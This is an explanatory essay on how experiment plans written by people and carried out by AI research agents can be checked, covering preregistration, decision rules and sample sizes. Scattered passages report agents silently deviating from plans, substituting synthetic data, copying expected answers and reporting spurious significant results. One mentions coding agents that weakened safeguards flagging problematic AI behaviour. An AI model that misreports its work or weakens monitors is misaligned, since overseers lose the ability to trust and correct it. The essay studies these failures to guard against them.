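# Experiment plans written by people and carried out by AI agents: how the work can be checked against the plan

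## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

An AI research agent is a language model connected to tools for reading and writing files, searching the web and running code, so that it can carry out a research task in many steps without a person directing each one. To test a machine learning idea, an agent typically looks up earlier work, writes the code, launches the training runs, reads the results and drafts a write-up. In 2026, these agents do much of the daily work at the leading AI companies, and the people who assign the tasks cannot read everything the agents produce. Some researchers propose a remedy already used in medicine and psychology. People would fix an experiment's hypothesis, methods and analysis in writing before it starts, an agent would carry it out, and someone would then compare the finished work with the plan.

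By mid-August 2026, the research organisation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). For October, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent days per researcher per day. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent work a week for a closer look, and roughly 50 of those go to a human reviewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That is about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The monitors check how agents behave on the company's systems, not whether the science is sound, but the ratio gives some idea of how little agent work people now read.

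Someone still has to decide which results to believe, and a fair share of them are bad. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures and OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. At October's rates, a researcher who delegates half-day tasks should expect more than half of them to fail or need human help, and the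 write-ups won't necessarily show which.

Errors in AI-generated work are easier to find in mathematics than in experiments. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6 and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The whole of a mathematical argument is on the page, so a reader or a proof-checking program can follow it line by line. An experimental result is a number that depends on a long series of choices about data, settings and analysis, and the write-up includes only the choices the writer thought worth mentioning.

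### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means recording a dated plan, before anyone knows the results, in a place where nobody can quietly alter it. Medicine adopted the practice first, from the top down. Government bodies set up public registries for clinical trials, the best known of which is ClinicalTrials.gov, and regulators in the United States and some other places require eligible trials to use them, according to *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* (2026). An entry lists who may take part, every outcome, the treatment procedure and the planned analyses. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, a reporting guideline for trials of social and psychological treatments, notes that major funders such as the US National Institutes of Health now require registration, as do the journals that follow the international medical editors' guidelines. These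 requirements are meant to prevent selective reporting, in which a team measures ten outcomes, for example, and publishes only the one that came out well.

Psychology took up preregistration later, prompted by an embarrassment in 2011, when the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that appeared to show psychic ability. Critics pointed to the lack of a detailed analysis plan, to selective reporting, and to analyses that Bem had run after the fact and presented as tests of a prediction. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* (2019) describes how other commentators then noticed the same faults in much of ordinary behavioural science. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that parapsychology used a prototype of the registered report long before mainstream psychology did, and that those reports contained fewer significant results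 than the field's ordinary journal articles. More careful researchers may also have been the ones who chose to register, so registration may not explain the whole difference. In economics, the American Economic Association opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013.

In a registered report, peer reviewers examine the protocol before the experiment begins, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome, provided the researchers follow the protocol. Preregistration alone requires no review of the plan. Gundersen (2021) draws this distinction in *The Case Against Registered Reports* and asks why AI research neither uses registered reports nor discusses them much. None of the twenty top-ranked AI journals offered them at the time, although Gundersen had earlier found that 81% of papers at the top AI conferences were experimental. Despite the paper's title, Gundersen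 is unable to make the case against registered reports, but does identify their limits. They suit only experiments that test a hypothesis, the extra round of review takes time, and AI conferences have a single yearly deadline that leaves no room for two rounds.

An AI agent needs written instructions anyway, so writing a plan is less extra work than it is for a scientist who carries the design in their head. But waiting weeks for reviewers seems much worse when the experiment takes an afternoon. Uptake of preregistration is also low outside AI. Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues (2026) write in *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?* that few life scientists preregister, even though doing so can make published work more credible.

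Clinical trials also have advantages that machine learning lacks. *Preregistration of exploratory research* (2020) points out that they often have one main outcome, a standardised method that auditors can inspect, and years of earlier evidence about the treatment. A typical experiment on a language model has several plausible outcome measures, custom code and a research question that is a few months old.

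### The division of labour

In this proposal, people write an experiment plan, AI agents carry it out, and people or other AIs check the work against the plan. Suppose, for example, that a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a chatbot lie less often.

The *plan* is the written specification of the experiment, completed before anyone sees results. It sets out the hypothesis (the new training technique lowers the rate of lying), the data (500 particular questions), the method (five training runs with the technique and five without, each from a different random starting point), the measure (the share of answers that a named classifier marks as lies) and the analysis (a comparison of the two averages). It also contains a *decision rule*, which states which results will count for the hypothesis, which against it, and which neither way. Here a drop of five percentage points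 or more might count in favour, a drop of less than one point or any rise might count against, and anything in between would leave the question open. The *executor* is the agent, or team of agents, that carries out the plan.

No plan covers everything. If this one does not cover answers that the classifier cannot parse, the executor has to decide whether to drop them, count them as lies or count them as truths. That decision is an *open choice*. Statisticians use the term "researcher degree of freedom", which *Preregistration in diverse contexts* (2021) defines as undisclosed flexibility in how researchers design a study, collect its data or analyse them.

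Now suppose the executor runs short of computing time and does only three training runs per group. Any such departure from the plan is a *deviation*. It is *silent* if the write-up doesn't mention it, because readers then can't allow for it. If the executor had asked first, and someone had approved the smaller number and recorded the date and the reason, the change would have been an *amendment*. To catch a silent deviation, a reviewer needs the *run record*: the logs, code versions, outputs and a list of all runs, including those that crashed or were abandoned. Without that list, the reviewer can't tell whether three reported runs were the only ones or the best three of nine.

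*Conformance* is agreement between what the executor did and reported and what the plan required. It is separate from *validity*, which is whether the experiment as performed supports the conclusion. Checking work against a plan applies most naturally to *confirmatory* work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. *Exploratory* work looks for hypotheses worth testing, and a plan can specify much less of it beforehand.

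### Two claims

The proposal makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that someone who did not do the work can establish whether it followed the plan, with much less effort than repeating it would take. The second is that a result deserves more trust if the work behind it followed the plan.

The work can't be checked against the plan if the plan is too vague to tell what would violate it, or if the record of the run has gaps. An experiment with either defect may still be good work, but no outsider can confirm that.

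Following a good plan makes a result easier to trust because it prevents the executor from trying many analyses and reporting only the best. Suppose the new training method has no effect, and each analysis has a 5% chance of yielding a "significant" result anyway. An executor that tries twenty independent analyses will find at least one such result with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the plan names one analysis and the executor runs only that one, the chance is 5%. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true inflation is usually smaller, but an agent can also try far more than twenty variants in an afternoon, which a graduate student would not do.

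A conclusion can be false even when the agent follows the plan exactly. If the classifier in the example marks evasive answers as honest, a training method that teaches the chatbot to dodge questions will pass every check, and the conclusion will still be false. Confirming that the work conforms to the plan therefore justifies trust in the result only if the plan is sound, and whoever wrote the plan is still responsible for that. The approach may still be worthwhile, since a plan is a few pages long and the run record may be enormous.

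### Who already works close to this

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning an AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. In OpenAI's account, people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. When the company sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on through design, coding, running and analysis to communication, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

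"Under human direction" is a much looser condition than "according to a frozen plan". Over the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, in which someone saw a problem and redirected the work. These interventions may well be why the tasks succeeded, but they leave no fixed standard to compare the results with afterwards. Under the proposal, researchers would have to record each substantive correction of this kind as an amendment, and it is unclear whether busy researchers would put up with that.

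A pipeline from the research group Lossfunk came closer to the full arrangement. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes its six AI modules, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and meant to take an idea to a finished paper. One module wrote hypotheses, with datasets, baselines and metrics. Another turned them into two files, `plan.md` and `agent.md`, which contained step-by-step tasks, clarifications of method and precautions against known ways of failing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used these files to run the experiments. Another module then reviewed the output, mainly to check whether the experiment had implemented the hypothesis and whether the statistics were sound. The pipeline had a planner, an executor and a checker, but all three were AI. In the project that succeeded, humans contributed only high-level approval to the experimental design.

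Three of the four attempts failed, and Trehan and Chopra list "implementation drift", a slide from the specified method towards something simpler, among the main causes in all three. In one of them, the plan called for joining a particular world model (a network that learns to predict its environment) to a tree-search planner. With 1% of the training steps done and time limits approaching, Claude Code announced a new strategy and rewrote the script around a simpler standard method. Comparing the work with the plan would catch that change immediately. It would not have caught the problem in another failed attempt, where the plan assumed training on a fixed dataset although the algorithm, Dreamer, has to learn by interacting with its environment. Following that plan exactly would have produced nothing of value.

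Four attempts are too few to estimate rates, and the executors were Claude models from 2025, well behind what laboratories use now. Trehan and Chopra's more durable finding is probably that human researchers make many "micro-decisions" while running an experiment, and that a plan for an autonomous agent has to spell these out beforehand. An agent's run can fail because of an open choice that a competent person would settle sensibly without noticing.

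Other projects focus more on registering the plan than on who carries it out. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template with extra fields for the model version, the date of access and the full text of every prompt. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) studies activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals as it runs. Before every experiment that cost money, its researchers committed a dated preregistration that stated what would follow from a null or unwelcome result. Software then checked the paper against these commitments, for instance using a ledger that links each registered rule to the verdict recorded in an output file. The researchers admit they would rather not have reached two of the registered verdicts, one of which was a refusal to launch a planned run. This is mild evidence that the rules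 constrained the work to some extent.

### Why alignment researchers are interested

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to find out when they do not. The companies building automated researchers want to use them for this work too. OpenAI gives this as part of its reason for building them, arguing that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Human contributions to work that OpenAI classed as safety and alignment also rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks, according to EconoTimes.

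Much of this work has no score that shows success. An agent told to make a training run faster can time it, but neither the agent nor the person reading its report has a comparable number for whether a model is honest, or merely honest when it suspects a test. Some of the work can be scored. Lossfunk's one successful project was on detecting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and a detector's answers can be checked against labelled prompts. Anthropic has also set its automated alignment researchers, which are teams of Claude agents, to work on a problem where progress was measurable. But the published success rates probably describe the unscored work least well. The rates in OpenAI's September post cover only tasks whose outcome an AI classifier could establish, and exclude uncertain cases. OpenAI calls measures of this kind complex to develop and validate.

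A plan might partly make up for the lack of an answer key. For a question such as "is this model honest?", people who understand the question can at least agree beforehand on what evidence they would accept, and a checker can then see whether the agent gathered that evidence and applied the agreed rule. This is a weaker standard than a score, because it tests the work against a human judgement about what a good test would be, and that judgement may be poor. However, people formed the judgement before there was a result to defend, which matters if, as some alignment researchers argue, the errors in automated alignment research will tend to be ones nobody notices.

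In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Agents of the same kind may well carry out alignment experiments, in which case the agent's own account of what it did also needs checking.

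## Writing a plan precise enough to check

The instruction "Evaluate the model for sycophancy" is too vague to check, because an executor can follow it in many ways. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter standard. A plan should be *specific*, covering every phase from design to reporting; *precise*, so that each part has only one interpretation; and *exhaustive*, so that it expressly excludes doing anything else. In the paper's example, a psychologist promises to use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale, a standard questionnaire, but is still free to drop items or to combine the answers into whichever score gives the best result.

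### An experiment on sycophancy

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Suppose a team fine-tunes a chatbot by training an existing model further on 20,000 example conversations. The team then tests the model on questions in which a user states something false and asks for confirmation, and the model agrees 30% of the time. The team suspects the training data, because the assistant agrees with a mistaken user in some of the conversations. It wants to know whether removing those conversations would cut the rate to 20%.

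The number of test questions depends on how often the team is willing to be wrong. By convention, it might accept a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and ask for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. If one model from each arm (each of the two groups being compared) answers its own separate set of n questions, the standard formula is:

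n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.20, and their average p̄ is 0.25. The constants z₁ = 1.960 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The first term is 1.960 × √0.375 = 1.200 and the second is 0.842 × √0.37 = 0.512. Their sum, squared, is 2.93, and dividing by 0.10² gives about 293 questions per arm, or 586 in all. (A common variant of the formula gives about 290, so even the sample size depends slightly on a choice that few plans mention.)

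This calculation leaves open whether both models should answer the same questions. They usually should, because some questions draw sycophantic answers from almost any model and others from none, and a shared set removes the noise this variation causes. Suppose both models are sycophantic on 15% of the questions, only the unfiltered model on another 15%, and only the filtered model on 5%. The rates are still 30% and 20%, but McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two models differ, needs about 155 questions in total instead of 586. If the executor asked 155 shared questions and then ran the test meant for separate sets, it would detect the drop only a little more than half the time.

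The calculation also treats each arm as one fixed model. Fine-tuning is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, and a number called the *seed* determines the random choices. Two runs on identical data with different seeds can produce models with different sycophancy rates. If these rates vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points and the filter has no effect, a comparison of one run per arm on 293 questions each will show a "significant" difference about 19% of the time, instead of 5%. Adding questions would raise this rate, because the test would become more sensitive to differences between the two models that come from their seeds rather than the filter.

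The team needs more training runs. The *unit of replication* is what an experiment repeats and counts, and for a claim about a training method it should be the run rather than the question. With four runs per arm, each summarised by a single rate, and the same assumed variation between seeds, a t-test on the eight rates has a little over 80% power to detect the drop. All eight models can answer the same 293 questions.

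### The parts of a plan

The table gives a full plan for this experiment, with a vague and a checkable wording for each part. The numbers that don't come from the calculations above are arbitrary, but a real plan would need to specify them too.

| Part | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Filtering reduces sycophancy. | Models trained on the filtered data give sycophantic answers less often than models trained on an unfiltered set of the same size. |
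| Data and exclusions | Use our chat data, cleaned up. | Start from the 20,000 conversations in the attached file. Remove those that the attached classifier scores above 0.8. Remove nothing else and add no synthetic data. |
| Model versions | Use a recent open model, and a strong model as judge. | Fine-tune the model file with the attached hash. Use the judge model's dated version, not its general name. |
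| Prompts | Ask the test questions and have the judge grade the answers. | Use the attached system prompt, 293 questions and judge prompt word for word, with random sampling switched off. |
| Seeds | Use several seeds. | Use seeds 1 to 4 in each arm and report all eight runs. |
| Baseline | Compare with the normal model. | Remove the same number of conversations at random, then train with identical settings. |
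| Compute budget | Train until the models are good. | Make three passes over the data in every run, with no tuning in either arm. Stop and report if the total exceeds 40 GPU-hours. |
| Measure | See how often the model is sycophantic. | Count the answers that the judge labels as agreeing with the user's false claim. Count refusals as not sycophantic. |
| Unit of replication | Repeat the experiment a few times. | Treat each training run as one observation, which gives eight rates. |
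| Analysis | Test whether the difference is significant. | Subtract the filtered arm's mean rate from the baseline's. Compute a 95% confidence interval from a two-sample t-test on the eight rates. |
| Decision rule | See whether the results support the claim. | For: the interval lies above 0 and extends to 5 points or more. Against: the whole interval lies below 5 points. Anything else leaves the question open. |
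| Stopping rule | Run until the result is clear. | Train exactly eight models. Compute no sycophancy rates until all eight have answered every question. |
| Failed steps | Fix problems as they arise. | Restart a crashed run once, with the same seed, and log it. If it crashes again, or a file does not download, stop and ask. Never substitute other data. |

The baseline is easy to get wrong without noticing. Filtering out sycophantic conversations also shrinks the dataset, so if the comparison model trained on all 20,000 conversations, any difference between the models could come from dataset size. An executor told to compare with "the normal model" could reasonably choose one trained on the full set, and the experiment would no longer test the claim.

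A plan needs to identify the model version in more detail than most papers do, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a model that anyone can download, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks for the file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and for any quantisation (compression that stores the model's numbers less precisely). The paper also treats limits on tokens, time and retries as experimental settings. If one arm has higher limits than the other, the experimenter may mistake the effect of the extra computation for an effect of the treatment.

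*On ML Experiments*, a practitioner's notes on reproducing machine learning papers with Claude Code, gives a good reason to include instructions for failed steps in the plan. Working with almost full autonomy, the agent kept using synthetic data in the full run, although the instructions explicitly reserved it for test runs. When asked why, it said the download had failed, and then downloaded the data at the next instruction. The instructions were already precise, so more precise wording would not have prevented this, but their precision did make the departure unmistakable.

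Poor planning also contributed to another failure in the same notes. The original researchers had used a language model to write search queries from the text about each film. Claude Code instead put the film's title into a fixed template, and accuracy came out above 99%. An experienced researcher would have stopped there, because matching a title is too easy a test of a search engine, but Claude Code carried on. A plan can include an instruction to halt in such cases, for example if accuracy exceeds 95% or if either arm's sycophancy rate is below 2%. The notes describe one person's trials and don't count failures, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

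### Counting the open choices

If the team writes only the vague version, the executor has to decide how strict the filter is, what to use as a baseline, which saved copy of each model to test, how much randomness to allow in the answers, which model acts as judge, and how to count refusals. It is easy to think of three defensible options for each. The baseline, for instance, could be the full dataset, a random subset of it, or the original model without fine-tuning. Six choices with three options each give 3⁶ = 729 analyses that all fit the plan.

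Only the filter and the baseline require new training. The other four choices alone, with three options each, give 3⁴ = 81 versions. An agent could run these on models it already has and see which looks best before it writes anything down.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how much the results of such versions can differ. Its example tests whether language models share people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring. There were 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor,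 to above 1.0.

That range somewhat overstates the problem for a plan about one named model. Changing the model or the question changes what the experiment studies, so the results shouldn't all be expected to match. The outlier rule and the system prompt are closer to the arbitrary choices that worry statisticians. But a researcher who wants to publish a claim about "language models" in general can pick a result from anywhere in the range. The paper points out that such a researcher could even present three of the nine models that agree as a robustness check, without mentioning the other six.

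### Reproducing a study from incomplete instructions

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured how much an agent can recover when a description leaves choices open. They gave Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the data behind a 2014 paper by the sociologists Brady and Finnigan on whether immigration undermines public support for social policy. The agents had to reproduce 72 published coefficients, which express how immigration levels relate to people's views. There were five levels of information:

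- the research question alone
- a description of the methods
- the methods and the published results
- the methods, the results and the original analysis code
- the complete package, including the paper and access to the web.

With the original code, both agents reproduced all 72 coefficients exactly. An exact match required the same odds ratio and z-score to three decimal places and the same marker of statistical significance. Without the code, Claude Code averaged below 1% exact matches at every level. Codex matched 1.1% from the methods alone but averaged 39.4% when it also had the published results, with some runs nearly perfect and others close to zero. Alizadeh and colleagues think the good runs probably recovered the original software's estimation routine and rounding, while the others used a Python version that was equally consistent but gave slightly different decimals.

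Most of the persistent mismatches came from four choices that the archived code specifies but neither the paper nor its supplement mentions. These were how to treat the code 999,996, which stands for "no answer" in the 1996 income data; whether to count people outside the labour force as not self-employed or as missing; how to sort each survey's education codes into three categories; and which country to leave out of the regression as the reference. The choices varied between runs but were defensible, and the number of respondents in the analysis shifted by up to about 1,000 per outcome.

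A more capable agent would not have solved this problem, because nothing in the description shows which of the defensible options Brady and Finnigan chose. So the result should also hold for models newer than the two tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The agents did much better on the direction and significance of the effects, which they got right for more than 91% of the coefficients whenever they had a description of the statistical model. An ordinary methods section was therefore enough to reach nearly the same conclusions, but not the same numbers. If someone checks an executor by repeating its analysis, and the plan leaves four such choices open, their answer may differ in the second decimal place. They then can't tell whether the executor deviated from the plan or only read it differently.

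### Prose, forms and code

Researchers can write a plan as free prose, as answers to the questions on a form, or partly as a program. Bakker and colleagues compared prose plans with form-based ones that psychologists and others had posted on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. The prose format gave researchers almost no guidance. The form had 26 questions, and a reviewer checked that the researchers had answered all of them. Pairs of coders scored 53 prose plans and 52 form-based plans on 29 open choices, from 0 if the plan did not restrict the choice to 3 if it restricted the choice completely and excluded every alternative.

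The median score was 0.57 for the unstructured plans and 0.81 for the structured ones, and the best plan in either group reached only 1.47. Two coders reading the same plan agreed on how many hypotheses it contained just 14% of the time. Without knowing that number, a reader can't tell whether the final report covers every hypothesis.

The marking was strict. A score of 3 usually required an explicit promise not to do anything else, which a researcher could fairly say preregistration already implies. But many of the zeros were for omissions, such as the 58% of structured plans that had no usable rule for outliers. The researchers also chose their own format, so the structured form may have scored better partly because more careful researchers picked it.

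Even so, the pattern of answers suggests that the form's questions explain much of the difference between structured and unstructured plans. The form asked for inference criteria, such as the significance threshold, and only 2% of the structured plans left that choice entirely open, compared with 85% of the unstructured ones. It didn't ask which software or estimation method the researchers would use, and 90% of the structured plans scored zero there. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) assessed whether someone could conduct each of 300 studies from its plan. The plans often lacked the necessary detail about methods, and fuller templates generally produced more usable plans. Later plans were no better than earlier ones, so practice alone does not seem to fix the problem.

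AI agents also seem to leave out parts of a plan that their instructions don't request. In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues had the two agents write plans for their own tests of the immigration hypothesis and then carry them out. The instructions listed eleven things the plan had to specify, from the choice of countries to the sensitivity analyses, but did not ask for a decision rule for the verdict. None of Codex's 20 plans had a section with an explicit rule, and only a little over half of Claude Code's did. The same plans included robustness checks that none of the human plans named, so the agents did not lack statistical knowledge.

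The missing rule can matter a lot. Another version of the instructions told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 under neutral instructions. Codex changed much less, from 3 runs to 5. Twelve of Claude Code's 20 plans under the slanted instructions had no rule for the verdict, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Because 18 runs ended in support overall, at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so too. The agent had written those rules itself under the same slanted instructions, so a decision rule is much better protection if a person writes it.

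*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* provides a template that extends the form to experiments on language models. Researchers must specify the exact models and prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and how they will treat refused or malformed answers. If another model does the grading, they must also specify its version, its prompt and what happens when graders disagree. They also report how many prompts they tried before writing the plan, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is legitimate, but readers should know, because the researchers may have kept the one prompt that gave the expected result. The template's advantage over the older form is plausible, but no study has yet scored plans written with it as Bakker and colleagues scored plans written with the older form.

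### Decision rules that a computer can apply

Lakens and DeBruine (2020), in *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable*, go further and argue that a computer should be able to determine from the plan and the data whether the results support the hypothesis. Their example is one of DeBruine's early experiments, in which 24 people played a game of trust with partners shown in photographs. The photographs blended the partner's face with either the participant's or a stranger's. Participants more often trusted partners who resembled them, but did not more often repay those partners' trust. The original paper reported this as support for the hypothesis that resemblance makes people more helpful. DeBruine had not specified beforehand whether one of the two effects would be enough to support the hypothesis, what result would count against it,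 or whether to pool two kinds of photograph.

The machine-readable version is a text file in JSON, a standard format for nested lists. It specifies the data, the exact line of analysis code, the number to take from the output and the threshold to compare it with. For each of the two measures, the program computes a confidence interval for the effect of resemblance. The smallest effect worth caring about is set at 0.2. The program returns "corroborate" if, on either measure, the interval lies above zero and its upper end exceeds 0.2. It returns "falsify" if the upper end is below 0.2 on both measures, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The interval for trust ran from 0.02 to 0.98, so the program returned "corroborate".

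Without the condition on the upper end, an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 would satisfy both rules at once, and the effect would count as both real and too small to matter. People reading a prose plan tend to miss such overlaps, but somebody writing the plan as a program has to resolve them. The decision rule in the table above has the same structure for this reason.

The software that comes with the proposal can also run a plan on simulated data and count how often each verdict comes up. For the sycophancy experiment, this shows that the original sample size, which is large enough to detect a ten-point drop, is far too small to rule out a five-point one. In the simplest design, each arm has one model and 293 separate questions, with no variation between seeds. If the filter does nothing and both rates are 30%, the rule returns "against" only about 26% of the time and leaves the question open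 about 71% of the time. For an 80% chance of the verdict "against", the team would need about 1,320 questions per arm.

Lakens and DeBruine acknowledge that their method takes effort and programming skill, and that a badly chosen test can still be machine-readable. They also consider it useful for researchers to discover that they can't write a machine-readable test, because the idea may not be ready for a confirmatory experiment.

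A complete analysis program is an even more exact plan, if the team writes it and tests it on made-up data before any results exist. It fixes even the choices its writer never noticed making. But it may not run on another machine. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original code and data for 221 tasks from 54 papers in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex got 62.1%. Codex often failed because software packages were missing or file paths existed only on the original researcher's computer. A plan written as code therefore also has to specify the software environment.

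Some of the same tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised every one of them. When the agents could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. This suggests withholding the predicted result from the agent that carries out a plan. In the sycophancy plan, the executor can train eight models and count answers without seeing the team's guess of 20%.

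People also overlook choices more easily in code than in prose. A colleague who would object at once to the sentence "count refusals as not sycophantic" may well miss the same choice in the middle of a 400-line script. It therefore seems sensible to state the claim and the reasons for the design in prose, put the settings in a form, and write the analysis and decision rule as code. A careful reader then has to confirm that the three agree.

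### How much precision is worth the cost

A plan that leaves no choices open is close to being the program. Its writer has done most of the agent's work, and has probably spent longer on the plan than the agent will spend on the experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* quotes a similar objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper replies that because such experiments are so cheap and quick, researchers can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. This is a good argument for fixing the choices that affect the result, but a weak one for fixing the rest.

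Even a precise plan can't cover everything that might happen. Bakker and colleagues revised their own preregistration until one of their coders gave it full marks. They still had to depart from it, because their first random draw of 250 registrations yielded only 31 of the 53 usable unstructured plans they needed, and one structured plan had been withdrawn by its authors.

A workable compromise is for the plan to fix every choice that could change the experiment's conclusion. The other choices, such as the name of an output folder, don't need approval, so the plan can give the agent a default for each and tell it to log what it did. Some choices that look trivial do affect the results, however. *On ML Experiments* reports that whether short texts are padded on the left or on the right can change results significantly, and few people would think to specify this in a plan.

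Agents could help find such choices. The team could give a draft plan to several agents, have each write the code without running it on the real data, and see where the programs differ. Every difference would mark a place where the plan can be read in more than one way. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the plan is clear, because copies of the same model may share the same habits. In the immigration study, analyses from different Codex runs had a median similarity to one another of 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for those from human teams. Agents from different companies, or a person who knows the field, would be more likely to read the plan in a way its writer did not intend.

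When a choice has no clearly right answer, the team can list every acceptable version in the plan, with a rule for combining the results, and have the executor run and report them all. For the sycophancy experiment, the 81 versions that need no new training would take little computing time. The plan might require sycophancy to drop in at least 70 of them before the result counts in favour of the filter. Running them all takes more computing time than running one, but the team avoids an argument about which judge model is best, and the executor doesn't get to choose the version it prefers.

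## Freezing the plan before results are seen

A precise plan gives no protection if someone writes or edits it after looking at the results. In the sycophancy experiment, an executor could run all 81 versions of the analysis that need no new training, see which judge model and refusal rule give the largest drop, and then write a plan that specifies them. The plan would leave no choice open, and the work would match it exactly.

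The result would still be misleading, because its p-value is valid only if the analysis was chosen without regard to its result. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. When there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of experiments. The smallest p-value from several analyses can fall below 0.05 more often than that. With twenty independent tests and no real effects, at least one p-value is below 0.05 64% of the time.

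Overlap between the analyses lowers that figure, but not to 5%. If every pair of the twenty test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 42%. With a correlation of 0.9 it would be about 15%, still three times the nominal rate. Statisticians call the problem *selective inference*: testing a claim with the same data that led someone to choose it. It doesn't require bad intentions. An analyst who looks at the data, notices that one outcome seems promising and tests only that one has also made a selection. (So has someone who checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good.)

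### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI agents report an effect that does not exist. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of a programme that helps people find work. Each dataset covered four sites and 2,000 participants, half of whom were randomly assigned to the programme. The trial had nine outcomes, including employment, earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them.

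The researchers told the agent in its prompt that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. A codebook set the general method, a regression of some outcome on the treatment. The agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the exact regression. With one analysis fixed in advance, about 5% of the datasets should have given a significant result. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of cases, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. The researchers also took real data from three published economics experiments and either shuffled the treatment labels or added an invented treatment. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these 102 datasets.

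These rates apply to an open-ended request, which gives an agent freedom that a complete plan would not. But the prompt also asked the agent to explain its choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so it was not an invitation to cheat. The agents' code was also sound, and someone who reviewed only the final program would find nothing wrong with it. In a related set of simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' finished programs on fresh data with no effect, and between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance.

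Most of the agents took into account that they had run many tests. Sol, Sonnet and Opus ran medians of 312 to 378 tests by their own counts, and adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests. But they never returned the adjusted p-value as the headline finding, and the opening of the written report gave it for at most a quarter of the significant findings.

The adjustments were also unreliable. A valid adjustment has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, including those it would have tried if the data had looked different, but agents count only the tests they ran. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sol the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's study of minimum wages and fast-food employment. Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the adjustment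 depended largely on chance.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

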